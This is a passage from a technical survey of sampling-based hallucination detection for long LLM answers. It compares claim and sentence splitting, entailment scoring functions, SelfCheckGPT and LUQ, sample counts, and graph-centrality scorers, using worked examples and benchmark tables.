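The results for Gemini fit this account. On science and geography questions, the two Gemini models wrote the longest sentences, with about 30 words and more than six claims in each. Splitting into claims beat splitting into sentences by 0.08 and 0.10 for these models, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for the other three. However, five models are too few to confirm the account.

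### Errors tend to cluster

The damage from mixed sentences would be greater if errors were spread evenly. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies the grader accepted 72% of the claims and 46% of the sentences. An average biography had 21.8 claims in 4.4 sentences, or about five claims per sentence. If each claim were right or wrong independently of its neighbors, the share of sentences with no error would be about

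$$0.72^5 \approx 0.2.$$

The observed share is more than twice as high. For the other combinations of model and question set, the same calculation gives 9% to 35%, and the observed share is 18 to 40 percentage points higher. False claims seem to cluster in the same sentences, which leaves more sentences without any.

If false claims cluster in the same sentences, flagging a whole sentence flags fewer true claims than it would if errors were independent. In Gemini's answers, 28% of claims are false and 54% of sentences contain a false claim, so roughly half the claims in a faulty sentence would be false, compared with about a third under independence.

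The calculation has weaknesses, however. Some claims from the same sentence are *nested*, meaning that one contains another, as "received the Herder Medal in 1954" contains "received the Herder Medal". Nested claims are often both true or both false, so five claims may amount to only three independent facts. The grader also judged the sentences directly instead of deriving their labels from the claim labels, so it may have missed a small false detail in a long sentence. If so, 46% is too high, as GPT-4o's stricter grades suggest.

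Variation in the number of claims per sentence also affects the expected share of correct sentences. If half the sentences had two claims and half had eight, about 30% of sentences would be correct under independence, rather than 20%. Differences between subjects could have an even larger effect. Suppose 95% of the claims are correct in half of the biographies and 50% in the other half. The overall share of correct claims would still be about 72%, but 40% of the sentences would be free of errors even if the errors within each biography were scattered at random. The published averages are not enough to determine how much of the clustering occurs within biographies and how much comes from differences between easy and hard subjects.

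### What fine splitting costs

A response contains four to seven times as many claims as sentences, so scoring claims takes more computation. Splitting a response into claims can also distort the evidence in at least three ways.

Splitting a response into claims can repeat the same fact. One example in the extraction prompt splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. The last three are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. If Collins had held a different post, this one mistake would make all three claims false. An average over the claims would count his post three times and his nationality once. The pooled AUROC also counts a repeated fact several times.

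Nested claims have some use, because a high score for the first and a low score for the last would suggest that the year is wrong. Repeating a claim adds nothing, as in another example from the same prompt, which lists both that Emory University competes in the Atlantic Coast Conference and that it is part of the ACC. *CREDENCE* would exclude this pair because it requires that no two claims be near-paraphrases. It also requires that each claim make at most one checkable assertion, and that the claims together cover the sentence and keep every named entity. The Collins claims might still pass, because each adds a detail.

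A claim that loses a condition during extraction is usually easier to support than the original statement. If the response gives a population figure for a particular year and the extractor drops the year, a sampled response with the same figure for a different year will count as agreement, and the detector will miss an error in the year. An unresolved "she" probably does less harm in a biography, where the sampled responses are about the same woman, than in an answer about several people. To limit such losses, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a second pass to refine the first list of claims and keeps each claim's citations attached.

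The extractor may silently correct errors in the answer, because it is a language model and may have better information than the model that wrote the answer. If the answer gives the wrong birth year for a famous person, the extractor may write down the right one. The detector then scores a claim the answer never made, and the reader gets no warning about the error. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), guards against this by instructing the extractor to copy claims word for word. The 410-claim check found only one claim that departed from its response, so the problem may be rare with a good extractor. Word-for-word copying also conflicts with the rule against pronouns, since a phrase like "her maps" would have to stay unchanged. HallDetect compares claims with a source document, not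 with sampled responses, so its results do not show how much word-for-word copying would help a sampling detector.

### Keeping the parts and the whole

Several papers from 2026 try to keep the precision of small units without losing the context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the problem with the statement that France had a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. The smallest claim, that France has a population of 64.5 million, leaves out the year and the territory. If a claim includes both, an error in the year alone makes the whole claim false.

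Their method stores such a fact as a *base triple* of subject, relation and object (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with *qualifiers* for the year and the exclusion. A language model checks the whole fact and marks the part that is wrong. The final score counts the base triple as one unit and each qualifier as another, so a fact with $m$ qualifiers counts as $m+1$ units. If only the year is wrong in the French example, the score is 2/3 instead of 0. Repeated units count once, so if the extractor attaches Corinthians to each of two trophies that Ronaldo won while playing there, as it may, the club is still counted only once.

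Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already graded for FActScore. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, depending on which of five language models it used. When each fact had to pass or fail as a whole, the error rose to 0.092 to 0.101. Counting repeated units separately raised it less, to 0.082 to 0.088. A rival system that uses plain triples had larger errors but ranked the biographies slightly better with three of the five models. TriQua's advantage is therefore mainly that its scores are closer to the human ones, but ranking matters more for locating false claims.

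The results in the same paper are a reason not to rely too heavily on extraction checks that use biographies. Two language models judged whether the original text entailed each extracted fact. For biographies, they judged that it did more than 99% of the time for all three systems tested. For answers about subjects such as business, psychology and virology, the rate fell to between 91% and 93% for plain triples but stayed above 98% for TriQua.

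Wang and colleagues split only the sentences that seem to need it. Their system draws a graph of each sentence, with entities as points, and joins two points if the sentence states a checkable connection between them. If the graph is in one piece and no two points are more than three steps apart, the system checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks the connections one by one, with the full sentence as context. In one of their tests, the system split about 37% of the sentences this way.

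They compared the new system with VeriScore, a claim-based system, on 2,468 sentences that both had covered, using balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class). The two were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest (0.738 for the new system and 0.744 for VeriScore). The new system did better when the task also included distinguishing refuted sentences from unverifiable ones (0.571 compared with 0.518). The new system relies on web searches, so the result applies only indirectly to sampling, but it suggests that many simple sentences can be left unsplit with little loss of accuracy.

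Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, show that splitting claims rigidly can make fact-checking much less accurate. They divided claims into slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, looked for evidence for each slot separately, and combined the results into a verdict. Across three models and four fact-checking datasets, accuracy fell in ten of the twelve combinations. The worst case was Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, a set of short claims, where accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the evidence again against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations that lost accuracy, this second check recovered 53% of the loss. Dey and Collomosse attribute the loss to the fixed slots rather than to splitting itself. A "when" slot alone carries much less meaning than a complete claim such as "Teodora Malin received the Herder Medal in 1954", so a sampling detector that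 uses complete claims should lose less accuracy.

Splitting a short statement can work worse than checking it whole, even when each part is a complete claim. Liu and colleagues gave models short claims together with the evidence needed to judge them. With two Qwen models, checking each claim whole gave F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 86.2 and 87.6, while splitting with TriQua gave 85.9 and 83.5. The scores were lower with splitting largely because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and reliable labels.

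These results are compatible with Bouchard and colleagues' finding that claims work better than sentences, because the tasks differ. The fact-checking systems had to return one verdict on the original statement, so a mistake about any part could make that verdict wrong. A detector for long answers can report on each part separately. It has the same problem only when it combines the claim scores, or when the truth of a sentence depends on a link between its claims, such as the link between Malin's maps and her medal. In the second case, the detector could also score the full sentence and flag it if it scores low while its claims score high. Long sentences tend to score low even when they are true, so the threshold for the sentence score would need to allow for length.

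## How is a unit compared with whole sampled responses?

After decomposition, the simplest way to score a unit is to check it against each sampled response in full. Only the original response has to be split. Bouchard and colleagues call this *unit-response scoring* and define the score as an average:

$$c_g(s; y_1, \dots, y_m) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(y_j, s).$$

Here $s$ is the unit and $\eta$ is the consistency function, which takes the sampled response $y_j$ as the premise and the unit as the hypothesis. Every sample has equal weight. If eight of ten samples fully support a claim and the other two give it no support, the claim scores 0.8. The main choice is which function to use for $\eta$.

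### Three consistency functions

Bouchard and colleagues tested three ways of turning the entailment model's probabilities of entailment ($p_e$), contradiction ($p_c$) and neutrality ($p_n$) into one number:

- *entailment probability*, $p_e$;
- *non-contradiction probability*, $1 - p_c$;
- *contrasted entailment*, $p_e/(p_e + p_c)$, which drops the neutral class and rescales the other two probabilities so that they add up to 1.

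The functions differ in how they score a sample that doesn't mention the claim, which should have a high $p_n$. Non-contradiction probability counts such a sample as support, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and so $1 - p_c$ equals $p_e + p_n$. Entailment probability leaves out $p_n$, so the sample scores low, as it would if it contradicted the claim. Contrasted entailment depends only on the relative sizes of $p_e$ and $p_c$, even when both are small. Its value for a sample is at least the entailment probability and at most the non-contradiction probability.

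Embedding similarity works badly for comparing a unit with a whole response because it suits texts of similar length and detail. An embedding of a whole biography reflects everything in it, while the embedding of "Malin was born in 1911" reflects one fact. Their similarity mostly shows that both texts are about Malin, and it would hardly change if the biography gave 1914 instead. The measure is also symmetric, so it can't show that a long text contains a short one. BERTScore has a similar problem, since most words in the biography have no counterpart in the claim. Bouchard and colleagues therefore left both measures out of unit-response scoring.

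### One claim and five samples

Suppose a longer biography of Teodora Malin, the invented cartographer, also states that she taught in Innsbruck. One of the five sampled responses says the same. Another says she moved to Innsbruck, which only hints at the claim. Two don't mention teaching or Innsbruck, and the last says she never taught.

| Sample | $p_e$ | $p_c$ | $p_n$ | $1-p_c$ | $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ |
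|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says she taught in Innsbruck | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Says she moved to Innsbruck | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mentions neither | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Mentions neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Says she never taught | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Unit score (average)** | **0.30** | | | **0.77** | **0.61** |

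With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that uses entailment probability flags the claim, but one that uses either of the other two functions does not. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the middle three samples, because all three functions score the first and last samples nearly alike.

Contrasted entailment also gives the second and third samples the same value, 0.75, although the third contains half as much evidence for the claim. When a sample doesn't address the claim, $p_e$ and $p_c$ are both small, and their ratio can depend on tiny differences. For example, changing $p_e$ from 0.03 to 0.01 and $p_c$ from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.25, even though the entailment model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.96 in both cases.

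### Silence and contradiction

How a method treats samples that don't mention a claim matters most for true details that few samples include. The next table compares four kinds of claim, again with five samples. The assumed probabilities $(p_e, p_c)$ are (0.90, 0.02) for a sample that states the claim, (0.05, 0.05) for one that doesn't mention it and (0.02, 0.95) for one that contradicts it.

| Claim | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
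|---|---|---|---|
| True and central: all five samples state it | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| True but minor: one states it, four are silent | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| False: one states it, four contradict it | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| False: all five are silent | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Entailment probability gives the minor true detail almost the same score as the false claim that four samples contradict. A detector based on it will therefore wrongly flag true details that a short biography can easily omit. Non-contradiction avoids flagging such details, but it also fails to flag an invention that no other sample mentions. Contrasted entailment falls between the two. None of the three can separate a true detail from an invented one if all the samples omit both, because the evidence is then the same.

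Sampled responses may very often neither support nor contradict the unit being checked. In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that 40% to 70% of sentences were judged neutral. Sentences are more prone to this than claims because they usually contain several facts. The figure may also be too high, because Luo and colleagues describe using the sentence as the premise and the sample as the hypothesis, the reverse of the usual order. If their program works that way, the order alone would produce many neutral verdicts, since one sentence can hardly entail a whole biography.

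Luo and colleagues use contrasted entailment but handle neutral sentences separately. They average the entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities over the samples. If neutral has the highest average and the other two averages differ by more than 0.1, they split the sentence into claims and score those. If neutral is highest but the difference is 0.1 or less, they treat the sentence as irrelevant and skip it.

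Luo and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1-mini's biographies by correlating each answer's score with its measured accuracy. The full method, which also groups sentences by topic, reached an absolute correlation of 0.71. Without the special handling of neutral sentences, the correlation fell to 0.51. It was 0.54 when skipped sentences got a fixed score of 0.5, and 0.56 when the neutral probability counted at half weight. These gaps are large, but they concern scores for whole answers. For a reader who wants to find individual errors, skipping is a problem because a skipped sentence gets no score, so an invention that no sample mentions could go unflagged. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in medical and legal texts, where a general entailment model may mistake a contradiction for a neutral addition.

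A simpler alternative replaces the probabilities with yes-or-no verdicts. *IUQ* (2026) starts with the share of sampled responses that entail the claim, then adjusts it for unfaithful claims earlier in the same answer, since a model builds each new sentence on the text before it. The claim about Innsbruck would get a share of 0.2, because one sample in five supports it. Five samples allow only six different shares, so many claims tie, whereas averaged probabilities can still rank them.

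### Earlier forms: SelfCheckGPT and LUQ

Unit-response scoring dates from 2023, when two of the five SelfCheckGPT variants used it. Manakul and colleagues tested all five on 1,908 sentences by GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Of these sentences, 40% had major errors and 33% had minor ones. The table gives each variant's AUPRC for finding sentences with errors, where chance is 0.730, and the correlation between its passage scores and human scores.

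| Variant | What it checks | AUPRC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 0.820 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | Whether the passage and each sample give the same answers to multiple-choice questions | 0.843 | 0.61 |
| Unigram | How often the sentence's rarest word occurs in the passage and all samples | 0.856 | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | Contradiction by each whole sample | 0.925 | 0.74 |
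| Prompt | A language model's verdict on whether each whole sample supports the sentence | 0.934 | 0.78 |

The entailment and prompt variants, both unit-response scorers, did best. They also beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, which reached at most 0.875. The prompt variant has a large language model judge whether the sample supports the sentence, so a sample that doesn't mention the sentence's claim should produce a "no", much as it lowers the entailment probability. This takes one call for every pair of sentence and sample, and Manakul and colleagues suggested the entailment variant as the more practical choice.

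Another experiment used the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the samples. The entailment variant's AUPRC fell from 0.925 to 0.912 for false sentences and rose from 0.661 to 0.716 for true ones. The samples were thus about as useful as a short reference text for finding false sentences, but less useful for identifying true ones.

LUQ averages contrasted entailment over the sentences of an answer. This measure drops the neutral class, so the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to 1, and LUQ's score for a sentence is exactly one minus the score from SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant. Zhang and colleagues preferred entailment because a sampled response may avoid contradicting a sentence simply by being irrelevant to it, but their formula doesn't provide this advantage, since an irrelevant response affects both scores equally.

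LUQ differs from SelfCheckGPT in which responses it checks. SelfCheckGPT scores only the original response, while LUQ compares each response with all the others and averages the results. The average describes the model's uncertainty about the question rather than its confidence in one answer. Checking every response raised the correlation with the original answer's accuracy by 0.01 to 0.07 on biographies from six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. LUQ's correlations ranged from 0.60 for GPT-4 to 0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, in absolute value. GPT-4 made fewer errors and its scores were tightly bunched, which left less variation to explain.

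The claim-level variant, LUQ-atomic, raised the range to 0.64–0.87 and improved on LUQ for all six models. Zhang and colleagues were cautious about this gain because LUQ-atomic and the FActScore grader both used ChatGPT to split answers, which may have favored LUQ-atomic over methods without this step.

Both methods did worse when Luo and colleagues ran them on later models. For biographies, LUQ's correlations were 0.55 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.33 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.32 for Llama3-70B, while LUQ-atomic's were 0.57, 0.52 and 0.24. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, the highest correlation for either method was 0.33. The two studies used different models, prompts and numbers of samples, so the drop has no single clear cause, but it suggests that the strong correlations of 2024 don't necessarily hold for newer models or a wider range of topics.

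### What the 2026 comparison found

Bouchard and colleagues compared the three functions on the same claims and the same ten samples per prompt. For biographies, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Model | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
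| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Entailment probability did better than non-contradiction and contrasted entailment in all ten combinations of model and question set, although its score and contrasted entailment's round to the same value on Llama 4's biographies. On the science and geography questions, its lead was smaller, at 0.03 to 0.08 over non-contradiction and 0.01 to 0.03 over contrasted entailment. It also did at least as well as the other two when the units were sentences.

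Claim-response entailment also did well against the more complicated scorers. It had the highest AUPRC of any claim scorer in all ten combinations, usually by about 0.01. Its AUROC was the best or within 0.01 of the best, and only graph-based scorers had a similar AUROC. These results make it a sensible default. CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.longtext.LongTextUQ*, the reference page for the software that accompanies the study, also lists it as the default.

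The result suggests that a claim's absence from the sampled responses is useful evidence against it. In answers of 80 to 156 words, most samples have room only for the main facts, which are usually true. An invented prize is unlikely to appear in many samples, and few will contradict it. Non-contradiction therefore misses the invention, while entailment probability catches it but also wrongly flags some minor true details.

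However, part of entailment's lead may come from the labels. True details that are missing from both the samples and Wikipedia are labeled as errors. Entailment gives these details low scores and non-contradiction does not, so the labels favor entailment. Labels based on human research into each claim could show whether entailment keeps its full lead.

The ranking can also change when judging whole answers. On the science and geography questions, averaged non-contradiction scores correlated better with answer accuracy than averaged entailment scores did for all five models (0.34 to 0.58, compared with 0.09 to 0.50). On biographies, the order was reversed. One possible reason is that a request for "some facts" about a mountain leaves more choice than a request for a biography. Two accurate answers may then contain different facts, which lowers the average entailment score even though neither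 answer is wrong. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging noisy claim scores may also have contributed to the changes in ranking.

### How many samples, and at what temperature?

A few samples are enough for most purposes. When Bouchard and colleagues varied the number of samples $m$ for claim-response scoring, going from one to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Samples beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Manakul and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their prompt variant, whose correlation with human passage scores was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty. The CVS Health software draws five samples by default.

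Using more samples makes a score depend less on chance. If a claim appears in 60% of the model's answers, a single sample will either support it or not. As samples are added, the claim's score settles near a value that reflects how often the model's answers support it. But more samples can't separate a true claim from a false one when the model's answers support both equally often. The early plateau suggests that most of the remaining mistakes are of this kind, so a user would gain little by going from five samples to ten.

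The right temperature is less certain, because Bouchard and colleagues used only one. If it is too low, the samples repeat the original response, including its errors, and if it is too high, they vary so much that even true claims lose support. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with LUQ, whose correlation with accuracy grew stronger as the temperature rose, up to a point after which the gains shrank or reversed.

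Two recent studies of other sampling detectors disagree about whether one temperature is reliably best. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the strongest detection at moderate temperatures, from about 0.3 to 0.7. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports no consistent gain from raising the temperature between 0.3 and 1.2, and the best value depended on the dataset. The CVS Health software defaults to 1.0, while Zhang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used 0.7. Someone with labeled examples from their own field should test several values before adopting any of these.

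### Long samples and the choice of entailment model

In unit-response scoring, an entailment model has to find one fact in a whole response, which gets harder as responses grow. Many of these models were trained on pairs of short texts. *DocNLI* (2021) notes that standard models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa, could take at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. Any text beyond that has to be cut or handled separately. The CVS Health software cuts responses at 2,000 characters by default, a little over 300 words, to avoid running out of memory.

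If the text given to the entailment model is cut off before the part of a sample that supports a claim, the claim loses that support. Claims from the end of a long answer are probably most at risk, because other answers to the same prompt often follow a similar order. Non-contradiction has the opposite problem, since a contradiction in the missing text wouldn't lower the score.

Accuracy can also fall when the whole text fits. On a benchmark of long premises, *LawngNLI* (2022) found that the best model not trained on such premises was 5 percentage points less accurate than the best model trained on them. The comparative study hardly tested this weakness, because its answers averaged no more than 156 words, so its results don't show that claim-response entailment would remain the best choice for a report of several pages.

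One remedy is to divide the sample into shorter pieces and run the entailment model on each. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) does this sentence by sentence, so the input is closer to the model's training data. The method has trouble when support for a claim is spread over several sentences, and it needs a model that reliably classifies irrelevant sentences as neutral.

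Luo and colleagues instead use overlapping chunks and keep the highest contrasted entailment that any chunk gives, which can hide a contradiction. Suppose one chunk contradicts a claim, with $p_e = 0.02$ and $p_c = 0.95$, while another is irrelevant, with $p_e = 0.03$ and $p_c = 0.01$. Their contrasted entailment values are 0.02 and 0.75, so the maximum comes from the irrelevant chunk and the sample seems to support the claim. Taking the highest plain entailment probability would give 0.03, which correctly shows no support. Contrasted entailment therefore works poorly with chunking unless a separate step removes neutral chunks.

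The choice of entailment model also matters. Luo and colleagues ran their method on GPT-4.1-mini's biographies with five entailment models. The correlation with accuracy was 0.63 with DeBERTa-base (the weakest of the five), 0.71 with DeBERTa-v3-large and 0.74 with GPT-5. The order was the same on LongFact. Bouchard and colleagues used only one model, an earlier version of DeBERTa-large, so a stronger one might raise their AUROCs. It might also narrow the gap between the three functions if it were better at telling silence from contradiction, but they didn't test this.

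## What is gained by splitting the sampled responses too?

Some scorers split the sampled responses as well as the original one. *Matched-unit scoring* compares each unit of the original response with its closest counterpart in each sample. *Graph-based scoring* pools the claims from all the responses and scores each claim by its position in a network of claims and responses. Both take more work than unit-response scoring, and neither was much more accurate in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

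### Matching sentence with sentence

For each sample $y_j$, a matched-unit scorer keeps only the best agreement that any of the sample's units reaches with the original unit $s$:

$$b_j(s) = \max_{u \in \delta_g(y_j)} \eta(u, s).$$

The unit score is the average of $b_1(s), \dots, b_m(s)$.

Suppose a sample has five sentences, whose probabilities of entailing the original sentence are 0.02, 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10. The sample contributes 0.91, and the other four values have no effect.

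Zhang and colleagues introduced the method as LUQ-pair, which uses sentences and contrasted entailment. They worried that long premises would make the entailment model less accurate, and their biographies averaged 206 to 307 words, depending on the language model that wrote them. LUQ-pair's scores correlated with accuracy slightly better than LUQ's for all six language models, by 0.009 to 0.029. Matching also makes embedding similarity and BERTScore usable, because two sentences are similar in length and detail.

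Taking the maximum means that a single sentence of the sample has to support the whole unit. If the original sentence is "Malin was born in Graz and trained in Vienna" and a sample gives these facts in separate sentences, the whole sample entails the original sentence but neither of its sentences does. Taking the maximum also makes the entailment model's mistakes more likely to produce false support as samples get longer. If the model wrongly finds support in 2% of unrelated sentences, a sample with five such sentences has about a 10% chance of producing false support, and a sample with thirty has a 45% chance.

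Non-contradiction probability is a particularly poor choice here. A sample may state that Malin was born in Linz, but its sentence about her maps does not contradict a birth in Graz, so the maximum is close to 1. As expected, matched non-contradiction did no better than chance on the science and geography questions, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 for all five models. Contrasted entailment has a milder form of the same fault, as it did with overlapping chunks.

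Bouchard and colleagues tested matching only on sentences, because matching claims required too many comparisons. On biographies, the best matched-sentence scorer did worse than the best sentence-response scorer for every model, by 0.020 to 0.075. On science and geography, it did better for three models, by less than 0.01, and worse for two.

LUQ-pair did worse than LUQ in all ten combinations of model and question set, by 0.02 to 0.09. This reverses the 2024 result, and the change of measure does not explain it. When Bouchard and colleagues correlated whole-answer scores with accuracy on biographies, as Zhang and colleagues had done, the correlations were 0.10 to 0.44 for LUQ-pair and 0.33 to 0.52 for LUQ. Answer length is a more likely reason. The 2026 biographies averaged only 80 to 96 words, so long premises were hardly a problem, while taking the maximum still had its side effects. Matching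 may still help with answers of several pages, but neither study tested answers that long.

### From answers to a graph

A matched-unit scorer looks at one unit at a time and makes no use of what else the responses have in common. Jiang and colleagues designed graph-based scoring to use this information. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the prompt once at temperature 0 and several more times at temperature 1.
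2. **Extract.** A language model splits the responses into claims.
3. **Merge.** Starting with the claims from one response, a language model goes through the next response's claims and adds those that the list does not already entail or mention. It repeats this for each further response.
4. **Link.** For every pair of claim and response, a language model answers yes or no to whether the response supports the claim. Each yes becomes a link.
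5. **Score.** A program computes a *centrality* for each claim, a number that expresses how central the claim is in the graph.

The graph is *bipartite*, meaning that links run only between claims and responses. Two claims are connected only through a response that supports both.

Merging makes the list of claims much shorter. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments, an original response had about 25 claims, so it and its ten samples would have had about 275, but the merged list had about 75. The ratio of merged claims to original claims ranged from 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on science and geography to 3.2 for GPT-4o mini on biographies, which shows that GPT-4o mini's answers varied more.

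The merged list can depend on the order of the responses. If the list already contains "Malin received the Herder Medal", the claim that she received it in 1954 is added because it contains new information. If the dated claim comes first, the undated one is left out because the dated claim entails it. A missed duplicate adds a node to the graph, which can change the centrality of other claims. It does not change how many responses support a claim, because the linking step checks every claim against every response.

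### Counting links measures agreement

The simplest centrality is *degree*, the number of links a claim has. Dividing it by the number of responses gives

$$\frac{\deg(s)}{m} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y_j \text{ entails } s],$$

which is the unit-response formula with a consistency function that returns only 1 or 0. Checking each claim against each sample therefore gives the same score as building the graph and counting links, with no need to split or merge the samples. If the graph also includes the original response, each of that response's claims normally gains one link, which leaves their order unchanged.

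Averaging entailment probabilities gives a graded version of this count, in which each link can have any strength from 0 to 1. Using a graph can improve on either score only if the graph beyond a claim's own links adds information that those links lack.

### A graph with three responses

Suppose three responses support four claims between them:

- response 1 entails a, b and c;
- response 2 entails a and b;
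- response 3 entails a and d.

*Closeness centrality* measures how few steps a claim is from everything else in the graph. With $\mathbf{s}$ for the merged list of claims, Bouchard and colleagues define it as

$$C(s) = \frac{m + 2(|\mathbf{s}|-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} \text{dist}(s,v)},$$

where $\text{dist}(s,v)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from claim $s$ to node $v$. The numerator is the smallest possible total distance: one step to each response and two to each other claim. Here it is $3 + 2 \times 3 = 9$.

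Claim c is one step from response 1, two from a and from b, three from response 2 and from response 3, and four from d. The total is 15, so its closeness is 9/15, or 0.60. Claim d is one step from response 3, two from a, three from each of the other responses, and four from b and from c. Its total is 17, and its closeness is 0.53.

Claims c and d have one link each, so simple agreement ranks them equally. Closeness ranks c higher because response 1 shares two claims with the other responses and response 3 shares only one. A claim therefore scores somewhat higher when the rest of its response agrees with the other responses. This is reasonable if a response with one error tends to contain others. It is less helpful when a single invented medal appears in an otherwise standard biography, because the true facts around the medal raise its score.

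Closeness also favors long responses. If response 1 made a fifth claim that no other response supports, the closeness of c would rise to 11/17 (0.65) and that of d would fall to 11/21 (0.52), even though c would have no new support.

The two studies also tried other measures of centrality:

- *Harmonic centrality* adds up the inverses of the distances, so nearby nodes count most.
- *Betweenness centrality* measures how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through the claim.
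- *PageRank* is the share of time that a random walker spends at the claim, if the walker follows links but sometimes jumps to a random node.
- *Laplacian centrality* is the relative fall in the graph's "Laplacian energy" when the claim is removed. For a graph like this one, the energy is the sum over all nodes of the squared number of links plus the number of links.
- *Eigenvector centrality* gives a node a high value if its neighbors have high values. Jiang and colleagues tested it, but Bouchard and colleagues left it out because they preferred measures with fixed limits.

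The measures give the following values for the four claims, with PageRank's chance of following a link set to the usual 0.85.

| Measure | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses linked | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Closeness | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Harmonic | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Betweenness | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PageRank | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
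| Laplacian | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Betweenness can't separate c from d, because no path passes through a claim with only one link. PageRank reverses their order. The random walker leaves response 3 by one of two links and response 1 by one of three, so d gets a larger share of its response's traffic than c does. Laplacian centrality instead scores a claim higher when its response has many links. The definitions don't settle which measure should track truth best, and Jiang and colleagues treated the choice as an experimental question.

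If every pair of responses shares at least one claim, no claim is more than four steps from another, and closeness rarely falls much below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag almost nothing.

### The first results favored closeness

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. They used 100 people from the FActScore biographies and 100 subjects from PopQA, a question set they adapted by asking for a paragraph of facts about each subject. Each test covered more than 2,000 claims on average, which GPT-4 Turbo labeled using Wikipedia. The baseline was simple agreement, the share of responses that support a claim. The AUROCs below are for ten responses per prompt.

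| Model | Biographies, agreement | Biographies, closeness | PopQA, agreement | PopQA, closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness also scored best in all six tests with five responses. The gain was larger for AUPRC with false claims as the class of interest. On GPT-3.5's biographies with ten responses, this rose from 0.756 to 0.859. Jiang and colleagues measured distances in the graphs and found that false claims tended to lie farther from other claims than true ones did.

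The graph's benefit depended on the choice of centrality measure. Betweenness and eigenvector centrality had a lower AUROC than simple agreement in every test, and PageRank had a higher one only on GPT-3.5's biographies.

Another experiment, in an appendix, was less favorable to closeness. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the AUROC of closeness was between 0.008 lower and 0.011 higher than that of simple agreement, although its AUPRC for false claims was still 0.03 to 0.05 higher. Jiang and colleagues were less confident in these results because the automatic grader rejected true claims more often.

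### The lead almost disappears in 2026

Bouchard and colleagues compared graph-based scorers with claim-response scorers. Averaged entailment probability was the best claim-response scorer. The table gives the highest AUROC in each family.

| Model | Biographies, claim-response | Biographies, graph | Science and geography, claim-response | Science and geography, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.671 | 0.673 |
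| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.669 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.664 |

The graph family leads by at most 0.009 and trails in two of the ten combinations. Even this overstates its advantage, because the table reports the best of five graph measures after the results are known, while a user has to choose one in advance. The best measure also changes with the questions. Closeness was at or near the top on biographies but trailed claim-response entailment by about 0.01 for every model on science and geography, where PageRank usually did better.

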